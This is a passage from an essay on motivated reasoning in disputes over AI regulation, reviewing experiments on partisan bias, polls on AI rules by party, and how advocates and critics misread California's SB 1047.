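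The two sides' movement apart is harder to excuse. In the same imagined world, one study on each side cancel out, because the first multiplies the odds by 3 and the second divides them by 3. A reader who discounts the opposing study because of what he already believes, and then treats the supporting one as new evidence, counts his own opinion twice. Background beliefs of the kind Jern and his colleagues describe might justify his shift, but only if he actually holds them.

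The study's finding that mixed evidence drove the students further apart is also the one that has held up worst. The students reported how much they thought their views had changed, rather than stating their views before and after. Guess and Coppock report that no replication that measured the change directly has found this effect. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) found that people with moderate views sometimes became more extreme, but not often. They distinguished this from cases where people with no real position formed one.

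Guess and Coppock gave 118 people online the same mixed evidence as a 1979 study and got very similar results. Their main objection to that study is that everyone in it read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of the evidence. When they randomly varied how much evidence for and against each person read, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

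### What the classic experiments leave open

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticize the two designs used in most research on politically motivated reasoning. In one, researchers describe the same methods but vary whether the conclusion is welcome or unwelcome, as Kahan's team did with the gun tables. In the other, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or an unfriendly political source.

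Both designs assign people to versions at random, but this lets researchers attribute a difference in responses to the motive only if the versions differ in no other relevant way. Changing the conclusion also changes whether the result fits what the reader expected, and changing the source also changes how much reason she has to trust it. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument about climate change research in 2019. Hutmacher and colleagues call the difficulty an observational equivalence problem, because what people want to be true is usually also what they believe to be true.

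Researchers have tried to measure the difference. Stagnaro's team, as described above, found that accounting for prior beliefs reduced the bias in table reading only slightly. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked participants separately whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study, and only some of them knew its result. Prior beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. This is good evidence that wishes matter, but asking both questions does not show which came first. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that someone may believe a policy works because she wants it to, or want it because she believes it works.

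*Rational Polarization* (2023), by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, goes further and defends some of the behavior that psychologists treat as a symptom of motivated reasoning. A person who looks hard for flaws in a study she disagrees with can expect to become more accurate. If she finds a flaw, she has learned something definite, and if she doesn't, she is unsure whether there was one to find. Over many studies, this sensible habit will predictably push her further toward her own side. On this view, an AI safety researcher who spends an afternoon on a report she disagrees with and five minutes on one she agrees with has not necessarily done anything wrong.

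Hutmacher and colleagues describe an opposing standard, under which readers should judge a study's methods the same way whatever it concluded. They also note that relying on prior beliefs is only as sensible as the way a person acquired them. Someone who chose her sources because she liked their conclusions can then follow Bayes' rule perfectly and stay wrong. Experiments can show which standard people follow, but not which one is right.

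Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, raise a problem with motivated numeracy that would remain even if the effect replicated. Kahan defined politically motivated reasoning as adjusting the weight of evidence to suit one's group, but in his team's explanation of the effect, described above, nobody does that. Numerate people either work out the right answer or stop at a first impression that pleases them. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that this involves "motivation to reason" but no motivated reasoning, so the result would not support Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition.

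Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a problem with the explanation. Numerate people did the arithmetic for the skin cream, where nothing threatened them, so the absence of a threat cannot be why they skipped it for guns. These people may have feared what they would find, but Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that refusing to do a calculation is still different from distorting one.

That seems right about Kahan's definition but too narrow as a view of motivated reasoning. If a person checks only the results she dislikes, her wishes shape which evidence she gets. Hutmacher and colleagues include differences in how much people think, as well as in how they think, among the possible mechanisms of motivated reasoning. In disputes over AI rules, the distinction would affect the remedy, because someone who misjudges the evidence in front of her needs different help from someone who stopped reading too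 soon.

### An experiment that removes the prior

The economist Michael Thaler found a way around the problem. In Thaler (2020), *The Fake News Effect*, he gave people messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing, whatever her prior beliefs, so that any reaction had to come from somewhere else. About 1,000 Americans took part in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. One question was about crime under President Obama, and it worked like this:

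1. Participants read that the rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million Americans in 2008, and guessed the rate in 2016. Thaler asked for a guess that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Say that a Republican guesses 60.
2. A computer picked one of two sources at random. One, "True News", always told the truth, and the other, "Fake News", always told a falsehood. Participants knew these rules but not which source they had.
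3. The source sent a message that the answer was either greater than or less than the participant's own guess.
4. Participants rated the chance that the message came from True News, on a scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. More accurate answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

The Republican has already said that the true figure is as likely to be above 60 as below it. A truthful source is therefore as likely to tell him "greater than 60" as "less than 60", and so is a lying one, so the message gives him no evidence about which source sent it. If he initially thought the two sources were equally likely, he should rate the chance that his source is truthful at 5 out of 10 whichever message he gets. But he may like the idea that crime rose under Obama. If he trusts "greater than 60" more than "less than 60", his prior about the figure can't explain the difference, because 60 is his own median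 estimate.

In terms of Bayes' rule, Thaler's model adds one more factor, which depends on how welcome the message is:

odds that the source is truthful = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive factor

For an unbiased person, the motive factor is 1. Since the design also fixes the likelihood ratio at 1, any difference in how a person judges welcome and unwelcome messages reflects the motive factor.

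In Thaler's experiment, participants rated messages that favored their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it. This gap appeared on eight of nine political topics, including immigration, climate change and gun laws, and was larger among stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants a year later, with his main predictions registered in advance, and the result held.

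Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics. Their errors tended to be in the direction they wanted to be true, so the truth was more often the unwelcome message. For example, the correct answer to the crime question was 53, so a Republican who guessed 60 would hear "less than" from True News and "greater than" from Fake News.

Half the participants could then revise their guesses, and they were more likely to follow a message that favored their party. This helps answer the objection that they were only showing support for their party, because someone who wanted to do that had already done it with the first guess and had no reason to change it.

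It is harder to rule out that people might give a hasty first guess and then, on seeing the question again, think a little more and settle on a view closer to their party's. Thaler found that participants spent about the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). This makes extra thought about the welcome messages unlikely, but it does not fully rule out this explanation.

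Thaler's participants gave welcome messages roughly a 62% chance of being true and unwelcome ones roughly 53%. That 9-point bias is about the same as multiplying the odds by 1.2 when a message is welcome and dividing them by 1.2 when it is not. Applied to the report on testing, a bias of that size would leave the advocate at 94% instead of 92%, and the critic at 38% instead of 43%. They would be 56 points apart, compared with 49 without any bias. The earlier example, with ratios of 6 and 1, assumed a far larger bias than the average Thaler measured.

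However, a small slant can accumulate. Someone who leaned this way on ten separate reports would end up with odds about six times too high. The conversion is also rough, since it uses reactions to a one-line message in an online experiment to estimate reactions to a long report that somebody might spend days on.

### Giving people a motive at random

Other researchers create a motive and assign it to participants at random, rather than neutralizing their prior beliefs. This way, the motive cannot be linked to anything the participants already knew.

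Democrats and Republicans know different things, so a Democrat may accept a claim that flatters Democrats because she has heard good evidence for it. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports two experiments that avoided this problem by randomly assigning identities to 1,411 American adults. The groups did not differ in prior knowledge, but participants still had a lower threshold for accepting claims that suited their assigned identity.

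A threshold here means how plausible a claim must seem before a person accepts it. It is separate from the ability to tell true claims from false ones, so two people may have equal ability while one of them accepts doubtful claims when they are flattering.

This is the most direct evidence that identity alone can cause the bias. It does not show how much of the ordinary gap between Democrats and Republicans comes from identity, because real partisans also differ in knowledge. The effect could be larger among people with a real stake, since an identity acquired during an experiment is presumably weaker than one built over ten years of friendships and jobs, but that is a guess.

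In a laboratory experiment reported in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), participants saw a signal that competing models could explain, and in one condition they stood to earn more if a particular state of the world was true. Most participants averaged over the possible explanations, as Bayes' rule requires, and the money made almost no difference to their beliefs. A substantial minority picked the single explanation that fitted the signal best, and their beliefs shifted about 8 percentage points toward the state that paid more. If this carries over to AI, motivated reasoning is more likely among people who settle on one explanation for an incident, because their preferences can then influence which explanation they choose.

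*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tests for motivated reasoning by varying the order of information, which should not matter to a rational learner. Participants judged real American ballot proposals, and in the first study they learned which party tended to support a proposal either before or after reading reasons for and against it. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, an endorsement should have more effect when it comes first. Endorsements had a large effect, more than twice that of a reason in favor, but the order made no difference. People seem to have treated their party's support as information about the proposal.

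In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start, so knowing their side while reading changed what people took from the same information.

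Little and Nunnari speculate that the people most prone to motivated reasoning may be activists, politicians and others who spend their time arguing, rather than ordinary voters. Prominent advocates and critics of AI rules argue a great deal. But the participants in this experiment did not have long experience of arguing, and practice might make people either more one-sided or more aware of the problem.

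These experiments support a more modest view than the classic studies did. Wishes bias judgment, typically by about 5 to 10 points in the designs that isolate them, and other things explain much of the rest. *Group Identity and Belief Formation*, which studied Americans during the 2020 presidential election, found partisan differences in what people believed beforehand, which sources they avoided, and how they weighed new information against old. An experiment on how people read a report would detect only the last.

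### Testing AI advocates and critics

Thaler suggests that researchers can apply his design to any factual question with a numerical answer, so it is the obvious starting point for testing the AI camps. The experimenter would sort participants by whether they support binding rules, then ask about figures most of them do not know, such as how many dangerous capabilities outside testers found last year that developers had missed. After each participant guessed, a source equally likely to lie or tell the truth would tell them that the answer was greater or less than their guess. Keeping the source anonymous also avoids the problem of sincere distrust, since participants have no view of its reputation.

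The experimenter would need to know which answer each person wants, which is less obvious for AI than for party politics. An advocate may dread a high number of serious incidents but also find it useful in an argument. Thaler's partisans leaned toward answers that supported their side rather than toward cheerful ones, so advocates might well lean toward bad news, but it would be safer to ask participants beforehand which answer they would prefer. Otherwise a null result could mean either that participants were unbiased or that the experimenter had guessed their preferences wrongly.

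Having few participants would limit the study but not rule it out. Thaler's estimate came from about 900 people and had a standard error of 0.6 points. With 100 people each answering as many questions as Thaler's participants did, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, so a 9-point bias would still be clear. Fifty advocates and fifty critics would be enough to show which camp was more biased only if the camps differed by more than about 7 points.

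Many people in these camps also know Bayes' rule well, and some would notice that the messages carried no information. They could then answer 5 out of 10 every time and appear perfectly unbiased, which would reveal little about how they read a 90-page safety report. It would therefore make sense to add a more natural test, in which participants read a real evaluation of an AI model and learn either before or after reading it which side they will have to argue. Because the side is assigned at random, neither their prior beliefs nor their opinion of the evaluation's authors could explain any effect of learning the side first.

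Neither test would explain why one person started at 80% and the other at 20%. To learn that, researchers would have to follow people from before they took a side, and many of the best-known figures in the AI dispute took sides years ago.

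## Motivated reasoning about AI among the public

The experiments closest to the AI dispute so far were done with ordinary citizens in Germany. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) adapted the table-reading task that Kahan's team had used for gun control. They tested whether people misread figures about an AI system when the figures clash with their feelings about AI, or with how strictly they want the government to regulate it. They preregistered both experiments and recruited participants from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, education and region. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 1,692 participants in the first experiment and 2,464 in the second.

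### Clerks against computers

The first experiment was about parking permits, which Germans in some districts get from their town hall. Participants saw the results of an invented survey of people who had recently applied for one. This is one version:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized clerks | 348 | 98 | 348 of 446, or 78% |
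| AI, with no human involved | 202 | 41 | 202 of 243, or 83% |

As in the original task, participants did not see the last column. The AI did better here, although more people in total were satisfied with the clerks. In another version, the researchers swapped the numbers so that the clerks did better.

The second experiment covered two subjects with more at stake. One table compared conventional and self-driving cars by how many test drives included a dangerous technical failure, using the same numbers as the skin cream problem. The other compared how well psychiatric experts and a computer program predicted whether prisoners would commit another serious crime if released early. The researchers dropped a case about detecting tumors because they had mixed up the labels in two of its tables.

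About half the participants in each case saw the same numbers under neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". These tables were the baseline, as the skin cream tables had been in the original experiment.

Before seeing any table, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about AI. Half of it covers positive feelings, such as finding AI useful or exciting, and half covers negative ones, such as finding it sinister or expecting it to make errors. Participants also said how strongly they agreed that the government should regulate AI more strictly. From these answers the researchers scored how well the correct answer fit each person's views, from 0 to 1. People who felt positive about AI scored high when the AI had done better, and people who felt negative about it scored high when the humans had done better.

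The researchers calculated a second score from people's views on regulation, assuming that anyone who wanted stricter rules would welcome a win for the humans. This assumption is shakier, because a person can want strict rules for a technology precisely because she thinks it works well. In these samples, support for stricter rules was only loosely related to negative feelings about AI (a correlation of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match).

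### Liking AI and wanting rules for it

Feelings about AI made no difference to how well people read the parking table when it had neutral labels, but they made a large difference when it had the real labels. Participants whose feelings fully suited the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw the neutral table, and those whose feelings fully clashed with it were more than 20 points less likely. Overall, only 52% of answers in this experiment were correct, about what guessing would produce.

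Feelings about AI had a similarly strong effect for self-driving cars. In the prison case, people did worse when the correct answer was unwelcome but no better when it was welcome. Age, gender, education and political ideology made no substantial difference to the bias. The 20-point estimates are for people at the two ends of the scale, so someone with mild feelings would be less biased, and the estimates are not comparable with the 9-point average that Stagnaro's team found among Americans.

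Wanting stricter regulation had much less effect. It made no significant difference in the parking case. For self-driving cars it had a mild effect in the expected direction, but regulation views also slightly affected the neutral tables, where they should have made no difference, so the researchers advise caution. It clearly mattered only in the prison case, and only when the answer was unwelcome, which made people up to 15 points less likely to find it.

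That weak result may come from poor measurement. Hemesath and Tepe had planned to combine several statements about regulation into one scale, but people's answers to them were barely consistent. Alpha, the usual measure of such consistency, was 0.34, and researchers normally want at least 0.7. The two halves of the questionnaire on feelings scored 0.94 and 0.88. Hemesath and Tepe therefore used a single statement, that the government should regulate AI more strictly. When they tried another, that each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effects went in the same direction and were clearly larger. The size of the bias seems to depend on which statement is used to measure views on regulation.

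The low alpha might just mean that the statements were badly chosen. But it could also mean that many Germans did not yet hold consistent opinions on AI regulation, as people do on taxes or immigration. If so, they did not have much of a position to defend.

The problem from the previous section, that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true, applies here too, because the researchers measured participants' feelings about AI rather than assigning them. The wording may have made the problem worse. In the car case, one answer was "self-driving cars are more reliable than conventional automobiles". A participant who had read about crashes might have rejected that as a statement about the world, even if she understood the table. The answers in the parking case were about which service applicants had rated better, which leaves less room for outside knowledge. The bias was just as strong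 there, so outside knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Hemesath and Tepe conclude that publishing performance data will not be enough to win over people with firm views about AI. They still think governments should evaluate AI systems, but they suggest looking for ways to reduce the bias and aiming information at people who are open to it, since more information is unlikely to sway the most biased. They also suggest an experiment that varies the source of the figures, for example an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank.

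The findings are hard to apply to advocates and critics, even leaving aside that the participants were members of the German public. Participants' like or dislike of AI biased them most, but advocates and critics don't divide neatly on that, since enthusiasts like Amodei and skeptics like the ethicists both want rules. Every table also compared an AI system with people or with older technology, so the findings don't show how anyone would interpret evidence about whether a rule works.

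### How party cues work

In earlier work, Hemesath and Tepe found that people's political ideology explained little about their views on AI regulation. They suggest this may be because politicians had not argued about the subject enough for voters to know their own side's position. That could change in the United States if the parties took clear and opposite positions, since voters with no opinion about AI could then follow their party's position on AI rules.

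Political scientists call information about where a party stands a party cue. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, in *Party Over Policy*, described four experiments on the strength of such cues. In the first, he picked 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong feelings about welfare and told them he was testing their memory for news. They read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. In one version, a family with one child got almost $800 a month, plus full medical insurance, food stamps, college tuition and a guaranteed job when the benefits ended. In the other, the family got $250 a month, few extras and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Cohen made the first policy more generous than any real program in the country and the second more stringent.

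The report also said that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the proposal and 10% of Republicans did, or the reverse. The students then rated their own support from 1 to 7:

| | Own party in favor | Own party opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservative students | 5.49 | 2.69 |

The policy's generosity had no direct effect on either group. Liberals supported a harsh program if Democrats did, and conservatives supported a lavish one if Republicans did. Nearly all of them remembered the benefits accurately, so they had not skipped the details.

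When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinions, the students rated their own philosophy of government (5.88 out of 7) and the details of the proposal (5.71) highest, and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican lower (3.25). Across the four experiments, participants denied that party had influenced them but thought it would influence other people, particularly their opponents.

Cohen argues that a group's position changes what its members think the policy is. A Republican who hears that his party backs a government job training program will think of it as teaching useful skills rather than giving money away. The fourth experiment supported this, since the cue changed both the facts people assumed about a policy and the values they saw in it. He expects cues to be strongest when a policy is open to interpretation and the group is relevant to the issue. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait seems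 to fit, since people could see it as a restraint on reckless companies if one party backed it, or as a help to China if the other did.

Cohen was surprised that both groups of students liked a policy more when it went against its sponsors' reputation. When Republicans backed a program, students rated the generous version 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. When Democrats backed it, students leaned toward the stringent version, though that difference could have been chance. If this holds for AI, a Republican senator who calls for strict rules may persuade more people than a Democrat who does the same.

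Following a party is not necessarily motivated reasoning. As the experiments on ballot proposals showed, people may treat their party's support as information about a proposal, which is sensible if they share its aims and have no time to study the details. This defense is less convincing for Cohen's students, who had studied the details, but they were a small group of committed partisans.

Later researchers have found that party cues also affect opinions on other subjects, with some limits. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a US free trade agreement and varied which party supported it. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa used two real welfare reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' preferences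 shifted when the party they supported had started the reform.

*Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) summarizes an experiment by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, which found that clear information about a policy can weaken the influence of party cues. Encouraging people to think harder did not measurably help. Cohen's students followed their parties despite having plenty of information, perhaps because he had chosen people who already felt strongly.

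### How AI became a partisan subject for legislators

People can take cues from their party on AI only if the parties have recognizable positions, and for several years the American parties had none. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) studied how that began to change in state legislatures, so its evidence is about politicians, not the public. In late 2021 and early 2022, the researchers surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2% of those invited. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% saw AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern.

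The parties differed on more specific questions. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Half of Democrats (51%) thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

The researchers then examined four sets of AI laws that passed between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a Republican introduced a bill on the software that estimates whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and some legislators objected that racial bias was not a real problem. Its supporters switched to arguing that nobody could see how the software reached its results. The final version dropped the bias requirement but kept the demand for openness, and it passed unanimously.

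In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, insurers and civil rights and consumer groups took opposite sides on a 2021 bill about discrimination in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. A bill on facial recognition the next year won some Republican support, after six academics had spoken or written in favor of it and only two witnesses had opposed it.

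From these cases, Jacobson and colleagues identified four things that can set off a partisan split: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who lobbies for or against it, and which older policy area they attach it to. The parties divided when a bill touched race or the size of government, issues on which legislators already had a side, and rarely over AI itself. This resembles the Zika experiment, in which Americans split over the virus only after reading material that tied it to global warming or immigration.

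None of this shows that the legislators misjudged evidence. The director of a trade association for bail companies helped draft the Idaho bill, and the software threatened those companies' business, so part of the cooperation there came from an ordinary commercial interest. The researchers also studied only bills that passed, which probably leaves out the most divisive ones. They think opportunities for cooperation have been shrinking since 2022 as company lobbying becomes more organized and vague concerns turn into concrete proposals. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann interviewed a researcher who also studied state AI bills and found that party alignments influence where consumer protection rules appear.

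### Cultural values and AI

Kahan's scales measure values instead of party, which offers another way to look for group loyalty. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021. They adapted Kahan's questions about individualism and equality and added measures of risk aversion and distrust of technology.

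Values were related to opinions about AI. The researchers' statistical model accounted for about 20% of the variation in support for government regulation, and about 8% without the direct links between values and opinions. Individualists tended to support the use of AI, as they do with other technologies. Egalitarians are usually more suspicious of risky technology, but they also tended to support the use of AI, even in autonomous weapons. The researchers suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken some of the hierarchies that egalitarians dislike.

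In 2021, AI did not yet have the cultural meaning that Kahan's theory predicted. Older and more conservative people were less keen on AI but also less keen on the government regulating it, another sign that opinions of the technology differ from opinions of the rules. The survey measured only attitudes, and only once, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It can't show whether values led anyone to misread evidence.

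### The polls by party

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI regulation many times since late 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, asked about reviews of new models, and the Miami Herald reported the answers in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Early in 2026 it asked about the pace of AI use, according to its article *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

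| Position | Everyone | By party | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | Democrats 77%, independents 72%, Republicans 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| The government should create a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release | 68% | Democrats 76%, Republicans 64% | Miami Herald |
| AI development should be careful rather than rapid | about 80% | Majorities of both, Democrats more | Fox News |
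| The use of AI is moving too fast | about 60% | Democrats more than Republicans | Fox News |

Democrats favor AI regulation more than Republicans do, but most Republicans favor it too. The gap is 12 points on a question about a specific review and 24 on a question about what the government has done so far. The gaps may differ because of the wording, since a Republican who says the government has done too little is criticizing a Republican administration. They may also differ because of who ran the polls, since an advocacy group has an interest in showing agreement. The same caution applies to campaign polls about particular bills.

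The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure proper use, while Republicans were divided. These results probably reflect Democrats' tendency to trust the government less when a Republican is president, rather than their opinions about AI. People can want more rules for AI and still distrust the people who would write them.

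The parties may be more divided over China than over safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to care about keeping the lead. That disagreement is at least partly about values. An earlier survey, Politico's *Poll* (2026), found Trump voters more optimistic about AI than Harris voters but still skeptical of letting the industry develop it without government safeguards.

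### A divide that is still forming

Most voters do not see either party as better on AI, which suggests that AI regulation is not yet a marker of party identity. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 20% of voters said Republicans handled AI better and 19% said Democrats did, according to a report carried by The Greek Courier (2026). Another 33% said neither party was good at it, and 24% saw no difference. Voters were less likely to pick a party on AI than on any other issue in the poll.

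Party leaders have not made it easy for the public to follow a party line on AI rules. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Republican leaders twice failed to get a block on state AI rules into must-pass bills, after which President Trump signed an executive order asking for a national policy that would burden companies as little as possible. AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* points out that the Democratic governors of California and New York signed oversight laws but derailed stricter ones under pressure from technology donors.

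The opinion essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that Trump's actions have made it clearer where each faction stands. Some AI companies may be turning into partisan symbols. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a pollster who said that the reputations of all the AI firms in his survey except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". A few months earlier, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

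Beliefs about AI's effect on jobs are also starting to follow party lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how they expected AI to affect the economy. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt. These beliefs lined up with existing political preferences, but the survey was taken only once and opinions could still change.

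Outside the United States the evidence is mixed. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and Germany, how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". Left-right position made no difference to the answers, while people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. These results pool all seven countries, so there could still be a left-right split in one of them. In Germany, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people and concluded that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment, so Hemesath and Tepe's view that ideology matters little there is open to dispute.

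The partisan divide over AI regulation still seems to be forming among the American public. Democrats favor regulation more than Republicans do, and the gap could widen quickly if the parties settled on opposite positions. But a majority of Republicans still want more regulation than there is, and many voters don't associate the issue with either party. None of these polls tested how people interpret evidence, so even a wide gap would show only that the parties disagree.

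A party-cue experiment would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one on AI rules. The closest is Wang's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial registered in August that randomly assigns 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither. Participants then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and social effects. Wang planned to finish collecting data by 1 November 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet. The trial does not mention parties' positions, and it is too small to reliably detect differences in how identity groups respond unless they are about half a standard deviation or larger.

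## Where bias can enter the assessment of a proposed AI rule

Anyone judging a proposed rule must work out what the text requires, how much harm it would prevent, what it would cost and how much proof to ask for. A politician also wants to know whether voters support it. Wanting a particular answer can affect each of these judgments, and small errors in the same direction add up. For example, an assessor who overstates the cost by a third and understates the benefit by a third halves the estimated ratio of benefit to cost.

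Unlike the experiments described so far, the disputes below involve the advocates and critics themselves. The evidence consists of bills, reports, polls and press releases, from which we can tell that someone made a mistake and whom it helped, but rarely why. Wishful reading, a deliberate campaign tactic and haste can all produce the same false sentence. Lobbyists are also paid to argue, so a misleading claim in a lobbying letter does not show that its writer believes it.

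### Reading the text

An accurate assessor reads the current version of a bill, including the definitions, and checks who has to do what. California's Senate Bill 1047, which was fiercely contested in 2024, is a good test of whether people did this. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

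Before training a model, developers had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. They could not release a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous acts, or comparably grave harm. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

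The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll that described it very differently. In that poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) told voters that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The size of the fines was about right. A developer could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, which came to $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. But few people would call a company that spends $100 million on training one model a small startup. The fines also applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the Attorney General had to sue to collect them.

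The poll also described the bill to voters as creating a new state regulatory agency, which was fairer than it may look today. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (April 2024) described a state entity that would oversee the development of these models. When the poll ran in August, the bill still included a Frontier Model Division. Legislators later replaced the division with a nine-member board whose main job was to approve regulations.

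Under the final text, the shutdown duty applied only to models that the developer controlled, although developers of open models feared they would have to shut down copies running on strangers' computers. They had better reason to worry about another clause, which barred a developer from publishing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "or covered model derivative" would cause critical harm. Derivatives included copies that other people had altered or combined with other software, so someone who gave a model away might be held responsible for what others did to it. Whether that is reasonable is a matter of judgment.

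Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, although critics were worried about cheaper changes and the drafters probably had those in mind too. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about the clause without either being biased.

The critics' forecast that AI companies would leave California is harder to defend. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) cited a consultancy's conclusion that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave. But the bill defined developers by what they trained, and according to The American Prospect it would have applied to anyone doing business in California. A company that moved to Texas would still have been covered unless it stopped serving customers in California.

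Supporters of the bill made mistakes too. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called it a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The companies had made voluntary safety commitments, but the bill went well beyond them with annual outside audits, a state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. Garrison Lovely's American Prospect article, which was sympathetic to the bill, got two details wrong. He wrote that the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training, which leaves out the companies that fine-tune models. He also wrote that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. In the final text, that condition applied to the largest fines, and the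 Attorney General could apparently ask a court to stop other violations before anyone was hurt.

All of these errors helped the side that made them, but their causes probably differ. The Chamber's poll question left out the $100 million threshold, the fact that would have reassured voters most, which looks like strategy. Wiener was promoting his own bill, so his description was probably strategic too, though a milder case. Lovely wrote on the day of the vote, after a series of amendments, so haste alone may explain his mistakes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) usefully distinguished people who disagreed about the bill because they had different philosophies of regulation from people who had misread it.

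Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This was almost the opposite of the critics' main complaint. He also asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement.

The replacement, Senate Bill 53, became law in late September 2025 (Carnegie California, 2025). It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require annual outside audits or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Because the new law is so much lighter, its record can't show whether SB 1047 would have driven companies away or prevented anything.

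### Estimating the harm prevented

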